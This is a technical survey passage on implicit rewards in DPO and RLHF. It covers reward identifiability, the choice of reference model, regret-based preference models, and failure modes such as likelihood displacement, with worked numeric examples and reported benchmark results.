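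In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that in reasoning, the endogenous reward measures how closely a step imitates the training data instead of whether it follows logically, a problem they call "mimetic bias". Their method samples several solutions to a problem, keeps those that pass a final check, and builds a consensus from them. It then adds a correction to each token's reward based on how far the model is from that consensus. They report accuracy gains of 8.5% to 14.2% over standard endogenous rewards. But without discounting, the corrections cancel along a response except for a term at each end, much as the soft values do. The total reward is still mainly the response's log probability, so the correction can change how quickly a model learns but has little effect on which answers the reward favors. Their training also pulls the model's logits directly toward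 those of the solutions that passed the check, and this outside information about correctness is a more plausible source of lasting improvement.

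## How much about the reward can behavior reveal in principle?

Suppose we know every probability in a trained model's policy, and the policy is exactly the optimum $\pi^*$ of the KL-regularized objective. We still can't recover the reward completely, because many different rewards lead to the same policy.

### What an exact policy leaves open

As we saw earlier, the policy can't reveal a constant added to the rewards of all responses to one prompt, because $Z(x)$ absorbs it. Rewards for individual tokens are much less certain. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that the following change to a reward never alters which policies are optimal:

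$$r'(s,y) = r(s,y) + \Phi(s \oplus y) - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ is any function of the partial text that is zero for finished texts. This change to the reward is called potential-based shaping. Along a complete response, the intermediate values of $\Phi$ cancel as the soft values did, so the total reward changes only by $-\Phi(x)$, a constant for each prompt. The KL-regularized optimum depends only on differences in total reward between responses to the same prompt, so it stays the same too.

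In the two-token example, let $\Phi$ be 5 for the partial text a and zero everywhere else. The first token a now earns 5 instead of 0, and the token after it earns $-3$ or $-5$ instead of 2 or 0. The totals are still 2, 0, 1 and 1. As a first token, b earns 1 more than a under the original rewards and 4 less under the new ones, but every probability is the same. DPO's token rewards are also shaped this way, with the soft value as $\Phi$. If we treat a whole answer as a single action, there are no partial texts, and shaping reduces to the constant for each prompt, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

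The policy depends only on $r/\beta$, so it also doesn't determine the scale of the reward unless we know $\beta$. Human comparisons can determine the scale, but only because people are inconsistent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means people choose the better response 73% of the time. If they always chose it, comparisons would reveal only the order of the rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) find in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy comparisons carry more information than perfect ones if the noise has exactly the assumed form.

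If the reference model gives a response zero probability, so does $\pi^*$, whatever finite reward the response has. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so anyone with the weights of both models can calculate the log ratio even for a response that neither would produce in a trillion attempts. But a response that never came up in training had no direct influence on that ratio. Skalse and colleagues note that the learned reward for such responses depends mostly on how the learning algorithm generalizes.

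This matters because optimization moves a policy toward responses that were rare before. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from a reward model's scores and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the result. Its responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The researchers prove that no score computed on a fixed set of texts can show whether a correction removed a bias or shifted it onto another feature, even if we know the true reward of every text in the set. A score can distinguish the two if the set also includes texts from the trained policies.

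### The identification theorem

If we know $\beta$ and the reference model, shaping is the only ambiguity left in the token rewards. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces this result to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of people making repeated choices. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved the version for entropy-regularized policies. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and choose any function $v$ of the state. Exactly one reward makes this policy optimal and has $v$ as its soft value. For text, with a reference model, that reward is

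$$r(s,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)} + v(s) - v(s \oplus y)$$

where $v$ is zero for finished texts.

For text, the proof uses the earlier result that $\beta$ times the log ratio equals $r(s,y) + V(s \oplus y) - V(s)$, so choosing the soft values leaves only one possible reward. To check that this reward produces those values, we work backwards from the finished texts. At each partial text, the soft Bellman equation gives back $v(s)$ because the policy's token probabilities sum to one.

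We can also find the size of the gap by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, a reward function has $nk$ numbers. The policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, which leaves one unknown per state. The two-token example has three states (the prompt and the partial texts a and b), six token rewards and three independent probabilities, so three numbers remain unknown. Kang explains the result by noting that behavior directly shows which actions look better than others in the same state, but not how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from what follows.

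### What would narrow the answer?

Cao and colleagues also prove that observing a second agent with the same reward can resolve most of this ambiguity if that agent acts in a sufficiently different environment or discounts the future differently. A discount factor $\gamma$ below one multiplies the value of everything after the next action, so it separates immediate rewards from later ones. In the two-token example, the true rewards and the shaped ones both give *a* a 61% chance of being the first token without discounting. Training a second model with $\gamma = 0.5$ would show which set is right, because the model would start with *a* 43% of the time under the true rewards and 90% of the time under the shaped ones.

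*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a test that a computer can run. The two policies give a system of linear equations in two unknown value functions. With $n$ states, the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the system's matrix has rank $2n - 1$.

Language models would be good subjects for such an experiment because they can usually stop at any point. The probabilities of stopping give the difference between the two models' soft values at each partial text. The probabilities of the other tokens give a second difference, with each soft value multiplied by its model's discount factor. Together, these differences determine both soft values everywhere except at the prompt. No further experiment of this kind can remove the constant for each prompt. Rolland and colleagues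 prove that if some part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions, as the weather or a stock market might, no number of experts can identify the reward up to a single constant. A prompt is the simplest example of such a part because it stays the same whatever the model writes.

Economists more often add an assumption than a second environment. They treat the reward of one action in each state as known, such as the cost of a new engine in a classic study of when to replace bus engines. With text, we could assume that ending a response always earns zero. The soft value of a partial text would then be $-\beta$ times the log ratio for the end token, and the rewards of all other tokens would follow. But this assumption is false when a reward model scores finished answers, because the whole score then comes with the last token. The assumption would then lead to precise token rewards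 unrelated to those used in training.

Comparing fragments of behavior instead of complete episodes would also reveal more about the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible step if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the total reward of each fragment. Annotators would have to judge fragments with different starting points and lengths, which is an odd task for text.

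Conversations introduce a further ambiguity, because the environment includes a user whose replies the model doesn't control. Suppose a response leads to thanks half the time and a complaint half the time. A reward of 1 for thanks and 0 for a complaint averages 0.5, and so does the reverse. The policy depends only on the average, so it is the same under both rewards. But if users always gave thanks, the response would average 1 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues show that if an action's consequences have different probabilities in a new environment, a reward inferred in the old one can imply any average reward for that action. This result applies only if the reward can depend on the user's reply, which is hard to rule out for an assistant.

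Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider what to do when no further data are available. They observe that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set that fits the data and treat it as the true one. They recommend choosing the estimate with the smallest worst-case error over the set, and reporting that error. In the three-answer example, the log ratios of C and A differ by 2, so if $\beta$ is between 0.5 and 1, the true reward gap is between 1 and 2. The best estimate is 1.5, which is off by at most 0.5. But if we want to know how much reward the first token of a response earned, the worst-case error is infinite unless the size of rewards is limited. Whether a policy reveals "the reward" therefore depends on what we want to use the reward for.

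### The choice of reference

The theorem takes the reference model as given. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) makes the choice of reference explicit by defining entropy relative to a reference measure that the analyst selects. Changing the reference from $p$ to $q$ adds $\beta \log(p/q)$ to the implicit reward, which can reverse the ranking of two responses.

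In the three-answer example, the implicit rewards of the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ rank C first when we use the true reference. With a uniform reference, the rewards for A, B and C are $-0.18$, 0.13 and 0.03, so B ranks first. With a reference of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, A ranks first. If we can choose the reference freely, we can get any ranking from the same policy.

There is more than one uniform reference for text, so choosing one isn't neutral. We can give equal probability to all complete responses up to some length, or to all tokens at each step. With a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and $\beta = 1$, the second option adds $\log 50{,}096$, or 10.8, to a response's reward for every token it contains. The two options can therefore rank a long answer and a short one in opposite orders.

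For a model with one stage of preference training, the right reference is the frozen model in the KL penalty, but most assistants go through several stages. Suppose the policy above becomes the reference for a second stage, with a reward of 1 for A, 0 for B and C, and $\beta = 0.5$. This multiplies A's weight by $e^2$, and the final policy gives A 74%, B 14% and C 12%. The table shows the log ratio of the final policy to three possible references.

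| Reference | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the second stage | 0.98 | −1.02 | −1.02 | A, then B and C tied |
| Original reference model | 0.21 | −0.79 | 0.21 | A and C tied, then B |
| Uniform | 0.80 | −0.90 | −0.99 | A, then B, then C |

The first row recovers the reward from the second stage, up to the usual constant and scale. The second row recovers the sum $r_1/\beta_1 + r_2/\beta_2$, which is 2, 1 and 2 before adding the constant. The sum correctly describes the combined effect of both stages, but no developer wrote it down and no annotator approved it. Its weights are $1/\beta_1$ and $1/\beta_2$, and developers often choose the values of $\beta$ to keep training stable.

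The model at the start of a stage is the right reference for asking what that stage rewarded, and the pretrained model is the right one for asking how post-training as a whole changed the model. We can't say what the finished model's reward is without specifying a reference. If a stage used supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the log ratio across that stage still exists, but it is not the reward from a KL-regularized objective.

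### Does the reward explain anything?

Every policy with positive probabilities is optimal for some reward, just as any language model is a soft Q-function for some reward. One objection is that this would be true of any behavior, so it can't explain why a model behaves one way instead of another. A model that answers every question with "when" is optimal for a reward that favors "when", but if it had answered "then", we would have assigned it a different reward and called it equally optimal.

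Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a result that makes the objection precise, although they use it for another purpose. For any policy $p$, the reward $\beta \log p$ makes $p$ optimal, with a soft value of zero everywhere. If we allow all rewards of this form, inferring a reward from demonstrations is equivalent to fitting a policy to them by maximum likelihood, and the inferred reward is $\beta$ times the log of that policy.

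The objection is correct for unrestricted rewards, but it fails once a reward has to meet some condition that a policy could violate. Simplicity is one such condition. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible answers, and the proposed reward is a weighted sum of an answer's correctness and its length. The policy and the reference give 999 independent differences between log ratios, and two weights must account for all of them. Very few policies would pass this test, so we would learn a lot from one that did. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour name linearity and sparsity as examples of structure that a class of rewards can encode. For rewards that are linear in known features, they show that the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at least for combinations of weights that affect behavior. But we must choose the features before looking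 at the policy. Otherwise we could define a feature equal to the log ratio itself, and every policy would have a reward with a single weight.

A reward also becomes informative if someone writes it down before training. With a verifiable reward, for example, we can calculate the target accuracy in advance. If the target is 90%, a model that reaches 60% is not optimal for that reward, even though it is optimal for its own implicit reward.

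The most useful condition is that the reward predicts behavior we haven't yet observed. Cao and colleagues give this as the reason for inferring rewards, since a copy of the policy is enough to imitate an agent in familiar circumstances. From the three-answer policy at $\beta = 1$ and its reference, we infer rewards that are one apart. We can then predict that training with $\beta = 0.5$ would make C overtake B and become the most likely answer. This prediction can fail, whereas the implicit reward fits the policy that defines it by construction. A failure would mean that the inferred reward is wrong or that training doesn't reach the optimum.

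### Do people's comparisons express reward or regret?

So far, we have assumed that people choose between responses according to total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt this. In one of their examples, a car speeds toward a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first has lost no reward so far, but most people would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a stretch of behavior by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have certain outcomes, this is

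$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{rewards along the way} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the highest total reward still available from a given point.

In the two-token example, the best possible total reward is 2. Starting with b gives a reward of 1 immediately but no chance of more, so its regret is $2 - (1 + 0) = 1$. Starting with a gives no immediate reward but keeps the best response available, so its regret is 0. If we apply the logistic function to rewards, people should prefer b as a first token 73% of the time, whereas applying it to regret predicts the same preference for a.

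If choices reflect regret but a developer assumes they reflect reward, the developer would learn scores of 0 for a and $-1$ for b, which are negative regrets, or optimal advantages. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this mistake is harmless if the scores are exact. The optimal advantage is the true reward after shaping with $\Phi = V^*$, so the best policies stay the same. Learning can also be faster, because the best action in each state now has the highest immediate score.

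Learned scores contain errors, though. Adding a constant to every step's score doesn't change comparisons between fragments of equal length, so this error can't be found from those comparisons, but it matters if an agent can choose when to stop. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues compared using the scores as rewards to accumulate with using them as a direct guide to the best next action. The results differed in 75 runs. In 73 of these, Knox and colleagues could predict which method would do better from whether the agent could gain by going around in a loop and whether the best policy was to finish. Text has no loops, but extra tokens could have a similar effect. If each token's score is 0.1 too high, 100 unnecessary tokens add 10 to the total.

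The two theories make identical predictions for complete answers to the same prompt. Both answers have the same $V^*(\text{start})$, and nothing follows either one, so they differ in regret by as much as they differ in reward. The derivation of DPO therefore doesn't depend on which theory is right, as long as the conversation ends with the answer.

The theories differ in longer conversations. Suppose an assistant can either guess what a user wants or ask a clarifying question. The question has little immediate value, but an annotator may prefer it because it leads to a better answer later. Knox and colleagues point out that the developers of early chat assistants learned a score for single responses and then trained as if each response ended the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since later rewards should count as well, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage,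 which already takes the future into account. However, the best available response has an advantage of zero whether the conversation is easy or hopeless, so adding up advantages would not measure how well a conversation went.

Some evidence suggests that people do judge by regret. Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than total reward did. Rewards learned by assuming regret also led to policies that fit people's interests better. However, judging behavior in a grid world is very different from judging chat responses. The theory also assumes that annotators can recognize the best decision, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less likely when people lack expertise.

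If the theory holds for text, it weakens one of the remedies above, comparing fragments of responses. These comparisons would determine every token's reward only if annotators judged each fragment by the total reward of its tokens. If they judge by regret, unlimited comparisons would reveal only the optimal advantages, which are the same for many different token rewards. We would know no more about the split between immediate and later reward than we did from the policy alone.

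## When does direct preference training depart from the theory?

DPO reaches the RLHF optimum if its data contain the true win rates, the comparisons link every possible response, and the network can represent the optimal policy. Practical training falls short of all three conditions. A typical dataset has one judgment per pair and covers a tiny share of the possible responses, and even the largest network has far fewer parameters than there are responses to score. These shortfalls affect the implicit reward in different ways, and most proposed fixes address only one or two of them.

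### One label per pair

Suppose 73% of people would prefer one response to another, but the dataset contains only one annotator's choice, so the chosen response has an observed win rate of 100%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this requires an infinite reward gap, so the optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability, however large $\beta$ is. Mohammad Azar and colleagues made this argument when they proposed IPO.

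In practice, the implicit reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses grows until training stops. The DPO loss for a pair is 0.0067 when the gap is 5 and 0.000045 when it is 10. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 5 means that the odds of the rejected response against the chosen one have fallen by a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. A larger $\beta$ slows this process but doesn't change its end point. Hu, Kong and colleagues note in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) that with one label per pair, the policies that minimize the DPO loss don't depend on the reference model.

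Fisch, Zayats and colleagues work out which policies these are in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024). They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that each response has its own adjustable score. The loss then approaches its minimum whenever the probability of every rejected response approaches zero and every chosen response keeps some probability, however little. A policy can therefore have a nearly minimal loss while giving almost all its probability to responses that no annotator saw. The assumption of separate scores is fairly realistic, because a model with billions of parameters can fit a few tens of thousands of labels almost independently.

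An explicit reward model trained on the same labels has the same problem, since it minimizes the same logistic loss. But developers can stop or regularize the reward model separately, and its scores are finite when the policy's training begins, so the KL penalty can balance them against staying close to the reference model. DPO fits the reward and trains the policy with one network and one loss, so it has no second stage in which $\beta$ could limit the policy's drift from the reference model.

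IPO solves the problem by giving every pair the same finite target gap. As a result, adding evidence that one response is better than another can move their scores closer together, as Fisch and colleagues demonstrate with three responses. If annotators prefer B to A and C to B, IPO puts C two target gaps above A. If they also prefer C to A, the best fit puts C only 1.33 target gaps above A.

Fisch and colleagues propose reward distillation instead. They first train an explicit reward model $r$, then adjust the policy until its implicit reward $\hat r$ has the same gaps:

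$$\mathcal{L} = \Big( \big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big] - \big[\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\big] \Big)^2$$

If the reward model gives two responses scores of 2 and 0, training stops when the implicit gap reaches 2. Unlike IPO's target, this target depends on how much higher the reward model scores the first response. If the data cover all pairs of responses, the policy that minimizes this loss is the exact RLHF optimum for $r$, whether or not people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

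The reward model could still be wrong, so they also developed a pessimistic version. It uses several reward models, measures a policy's improvement over the reference model with whichever one gives the smallest value, and seeks the policy that maximizes that value. In practice, training fits the policy to whichever reward model it already matches best and adds a penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$.

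To test this, they built training sets of 30,000 pairs of summaries in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. A separate reward model, which tended to favor longer summaries, labeled the pairs and scored the final results. When longer summaries won at most half of the pairs, every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO, and distilling from several reward models generally worked best. But the researchers had trained those reward models on subsets with five different length biases, so they knew which bias to protect against. Using several checkpoints of a single reward model did not help. On ordinary helpfulness data, the advantage was small. The policy distilled from several reward models won 65.8% of comparisons with the starting model, against 64.2% for DPO.

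### Responses that no one compared

When annotators compare only responses A and C, the DPO loss doesn't determine the probability of a third response, B. Nearly all possible text responses are, like B, never compared. In *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested an easy case by pairing prompts with answers to unrelated prompts. People would almost never prefer such an answer, so its implicit reward should be far below that of a rejected answer written for the prompt, but after DPO training it was not much lower.

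They replace the Bradley-Terry model with an energy-based model of which response people would rate best:

$$p(y \text{ is best} \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

The energy is $-r$, and the sum covers every possible response. For the three-answer example, the model predicts that people would choose C as the best answer 67% of the time, B 24% and A 9%. Hong and colleagues prove that if $r$ is the implicit reward, exactly one set of implicit rewards best fits these probabilities, up to a constant for each prompt. They also prove that the corresponding policy is the RLHF optimum.

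This comparison with Bradley-Terry is somewhat uneven. The energy-based model's guarantee of a unique fit applies to the full distribution of best responses, whereas the Bradley-Terry problem arises when comparisons are missing. Given the true win rates for enough pairs to link all the responses, the Bradley-Terry fit is also unique. With a finite sample, the energy-based model fits best when it gives responses outside the sample no chance of being best, which would send their implicit rewards to minus infinity. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the energy-based model should do better on real data.

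The training method that Hong and colleagues derive from it, called energy preference alignment (EPA), has a more straightforward advantage. It adds answers to other prompts in the same batch as extra rejected responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EPA}} = -\log \frac{e^{\hat r(y_w)}}{e^{\hat r(y_w)} + e^{\hat r(y_l)} + \sum_j e^{\hat r(y_j)}}$$

Suppose the chosen response has an implicit reward of 1, and the rejected response and two mismatched answers each have 0. The DPO loss is 0.31, whatever the rewards of the mismatched answers. The EPA loss is 0.74, and falls to 0.34 if the rewards of both mismatched answers drop to $-3$.

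The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with several responses scored by GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2, EPA had a length-controlled win rate of 19.2%, compared with 17.4% for DPO and 13.0% for IPO. With all four responses to each prompt, EPA reached 22.0% and the Plackett-Luce version of DPO reached 16.0%. Training with only mismatched answers as negatives gave 9.4%, much worse than DPO, so mismatched answers help only when added to the real rejected responses. Much of the gain may not depend on the new preference model, because adding a constant margin to both losses brought DPO to 22.3% and EPA to 23.0%.

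### Rewards that the network cannot express

Even unlimited comparisons of every pair don't guarantee a good result, because a network with a fixed set of parameters can produce only some policies, and therefore only some implicit rewards. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe DPO as a projection. Among the rewards the network can express, DPO finds the one whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones. It measures closeness by KL divergence and weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data. The weights don't matter if the network can express the true reward, but otherwise the result depends on which pairs the developers collected.

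Their example has a policy with a single parameter $\theta$ and three responses, good, fair and poor, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The policy gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1, and the reference model has $\theta = 0$. Raising the probability of the fair response relative to the poor one therefore always lowers the probability of the good one. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between fair and poor, and $\beta = 1$. People prefer the fair response 73% of the time, so DPO fits a reward gap of 1 between the two, which requires $\theta = 1$.

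| Response | True reward | Reference | DPO | Best policy for the RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3 | 33% | 9% | 67% |
| Fair | 2 | 33% | 67% | 9% |
| Poor | 1 | 33% | 24% | 24% |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.42 |

DPO has reversed the order of the two best responses and reduced the average reward. RLHF with an accurate reward model could not have reduced it, because the reference model is one of the available policies and has no KL penalty, so the best policy must have at least as much average reward. The data here contain the true win rates and the optimization is exact, so neither noise nor poor training caused the reduction. If all three pairs were equally common, DPO would instead raise the probability of the good response to 48%.

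A one-parameter policy is an extreme case, and the example doesn't show how often large models reverse preferences. But it means a low DPO loss on one mixture of pairs is not evidence that the model has learned to rank the responses in another mixture correctly.

The remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose is called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable number $\delta(y)$ to each response's implicit reward, so that the policy no longer has to account for the whole reward. These numbers must satisfy

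$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \delta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = 0$$

which means that adding $\delta$ to the reward wouldn't change the direction in which RLHF first moves the policy. In the example, the condition requires $\delta$ to be equal for good and fair. The true rewards of 3, 2 and 1 then split into an implicit reward of 0.5, $-0.5$ and 0 plus a $\delta$ of 2.5, 2.5 and 1. This reproduces every win rate, so the frequencies no longer matter as long as all three pairs occur. The resulting policy has $\theta = -0.5/\beta$, which agrees with the RLHF optimum when $\beta$ is large. At $\beta = 1$ it gives the good response 51%, which falls short of 67% but is a move in the right direction.

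An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. After fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, it scored 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's gain is large, but it may not come from the mechanism in the theory. The practical version adds two numbers per training pair and a penalty for violating the condition. Language models have far more parameters than there are added numbers, so the gradients in the condition are probably linearly independent. In that case, only $\delta = 0$ satisfies the condition exactly, and the added numbers have an effect only because the penalty allows small violations.

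### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends on the difference between two log ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses both start with a log probability of $-10$, and training moves them to $-12$ and $-20$. With $\beta = 0.1$, their implicit rewards are $-0.2$ and $-1.0$, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.37, but the chosen response is 7.4 times less likely than before. The loss would be the same if the rejected response had stayed at $-10$ and the chosen one had risen to $-2$, which would give the chosen response a probability of 13.5% instead of 0.0006%.

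Researchers call this fall in the probability of chosen responses likelihood displacement. Where the lost probability goes depends on what the responses have in common. Fisch and colleagues study a simple model that gives each word a probability and ignores word order. Suppose its vocabulary is "the", "food", "was", "good" and "bad", all equally likely at first, and annotators prefer "the food was good" to "the food was bad". DPO raises the score of "good" and lowers that of "bad" by the same amount. The probability of the chosen sentence starts at 0.16% and rises at first, but it has fallen to 0.06% by the time each score has moved by 2. By then, the probability of "good good good good" has risen from 0.16% to 24%. Real language models account for word order, so they are less vulnerable to this failure.

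Displacement is most worrying when both responses are refusals. For example, a user might ask for dangerous instructions, and an annotator might prefer a polite refusal to a blunt one. Suppose an internal feature has strength 1 in the polite refusal, 2 in the blunt one and 0 in a harmful answer. If training adjusts only the weight $\theta$ on this feature, the probabilities at $\beta = 1$ change as follows.

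| Response | Start | θ = −1 | θ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal (chosen) | 45% | 51% | 36% |
| Blunt refusal (rejected) | 45% | 19% | 5% |
| Harmful answer (never shown) | 10% | 31% | 59% |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The loss improves throughout, but the model becomes much more likely to comply. This is a constructed case in which a single feature accounts for the whole effect, but Noam Razin and colleagues have suggested a related cause in real models, where displacement occurs when the chosen and rejected responses have similar internal representations. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) lists other explanations, including a "squeezing effect", in which the softmax redistributes probability when training makes rejected responses less likely.

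Guo and colleagues argue that these accounts of training dynamics overlook a weakness in the loss itself, which they call likelihood underdetermination. Adding the same constant to both log probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine how likely either response should be. To find the cause, they rewrite the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs of responses, as a sum of two parts:

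$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_y\big[s(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] \;+\; \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12 \,\big\|\, \sigma(\hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2))\big)\Big]$$

Here $s(y)$ is the response's average win rate minus one half. The first part raises the probability of responses that usually win and lowers that of responses that usually lose. The second part measures the KL divergence between a fair coin and one whose chance of heads is the win rate that the implicit rewards predict. This divergence is zero only if that win rate is 50%, so the second part pulls every implicit reward gap toward zero. It doesn't depend on people's preferences, so one can calculate it for unlabeled responses. Over all possible pairs, it keeps the policy near the reference model. But standard DPO includes only the labeled pairs, and shifting the implicit rewards of both responses in a pair equally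 doesn't change the second part.

Their fix, proximalized preference optimization (PRO), restores the missing pairs with little computation by treating all unlabeled responses as a single response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labeled ones. In the example with log probabilities of $-12$ and $-20$, this combined response has a log ratio of almost exactly zero, while the chosen response has $-2$. The loss now includes this comparison and pushes the chosen response's probability back up. Guo and colleagues prove that at the optimum, every response with an above-average win rate has gained probability relative to the unlabeled ones. However, PRO can't control how probability moves within the combined response. If that response includes both safe and harmful answers, shifting probability from one to the other doesn't change the loss.

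Guo and colleagues report that PRO raised the probability of chosen responses. On UltraFeedback, the version for paired responses reached a length-controlled win rate of 20.2% on AlpacaEval 2, against 18.4% for DPO. It also scored 29.0% on a test of following precise instructions, against 19.2% for DPO. In another experiment, they discarded 99% of the responses labeled "good" and trained on the rest. The model wrote mostly repetitive or meaningless text, and raising $\beta$ by a factor of 10 or 100 didn't fix it. Increasing the weight on the second part of the loss from 2.5 to 17.5 raised the win rate from 6% to 57%. This is good evidence that $\beta$ alone doesn't adequately control how far a policy drifts from its reference model.

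Reward distillation doesn't fully solve this problem, because its loss also depends only on differences between responses. With the same labeled pairs, it gives the difference a finite target but still allows the probabilities of both responses to fall together. The pessimistic version limits this with an added KL penalty, which grows when the policy assigns low probability to responses that the reference model often gives.

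### Does the optimum have to agree with people?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim to have found another hidden assumption. They argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the other one. This requires

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

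so it fails if the reference model favors the worse response too strongly. According to their theorem, the two methods then pursue different objectives. RLHF balances reward against the KL penalty, while DPO only improves on the reference model's odds.

The three-answer example contradicts the theorem. People prefer C to B, but at $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy gives C a probability of 34% and B 38%. The condition fails because its left side, $\log(0.1/0.3) = -1.10$, is less than its right side, $-1$. Yet the implicit rewards, 1.23 for C and 0.23 for B, give the correct rate at which people prefer C, 73%. With the true win rates for all pairs, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is still exactly the RLHF optimum. The derivation of DPO substitutes an expression for the reward gap into the Bradley-Terry model, and this substitution is valid whichever response the optimal policy makes more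 likely. It requires only that the policy has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the other, which the optimal policy always does.

Yang and colleagues also argue that a poor reference model makes the DPO gradient small, which could leave the policy stuck favoring the worse response. But the weight on each pair starts at one half for any reference model, because it depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference. Suppose the reference model favors the rejected response 1,000 to 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is still 0.33 when the two responses become equally likely. At $\beta = 1$, it is only 0.001 at that point, so training could stall in practice. With one label per pair, the larger danger is that the gap between the two responses never stops growing.

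Yang and colleagues' remaining argument is that a policy trained by either method can improve on the reference model and still usually give the worse answer. They acknowledge this for RLHF and call it the optimal trade-off. Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds constraints to the RLHF objective that favor policies in which the preferred response is the more likely one. They report state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks. CPO may well be a better objective for some purposes, but its target differs from that of ordinary RLHF, so it doesn't restore a broken equivalence. Comparing raw probabilities can also be a poor test of quality, because it favors short answers.

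### Should probabilities match preferences?

Hu and colleagues also criticize DPO's target. They regard a policy as ideal if its probabilities are proportional to $e^{r}$, so that when it gives one of two responses, it chooses each as often as people prefer it to the other. For the three answers, the ideal policy gives A 9% of the time, B 24% and C 67%. They prove that DPO, IPO and a broad family of related losses cannot improve the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference model is already ideal.

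The example shows why. If the reference model already has the ideal probabilities, the DPO target at $\beta = 1$ multiplies them by $e^{r}$ again, giving 2%, 12% and 87%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the target approaches 100% for C. The RLHF objective has the same target, so the criticism applies to both methods. Whether it is a good criticism depends on the prompt. Matching how often people choose each answer is reasonable for a request to recommend a novel. But if 73% of annotators prefer a correct proof to a flawed one, few developers would want the model to produce the flawed proof in 27% of the cases where it writes one of the two.

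Their alternative, explicit preference optimization (EXPO), has two versions. One uses the loss

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

and the other trains the policy's predicted win rate toward a weighted average of the reference model's prediction and the annotator's choice. The paper's subtitle says that there is no need for an implicit reward model, but the first term above is the Bradley-Terry loss with $\log \pi_\theta$ as the reward. EXPO has changed the implicit reward instead of removing it, and like CPO it compares the raw probabilities of responses that may differ greatly in length.

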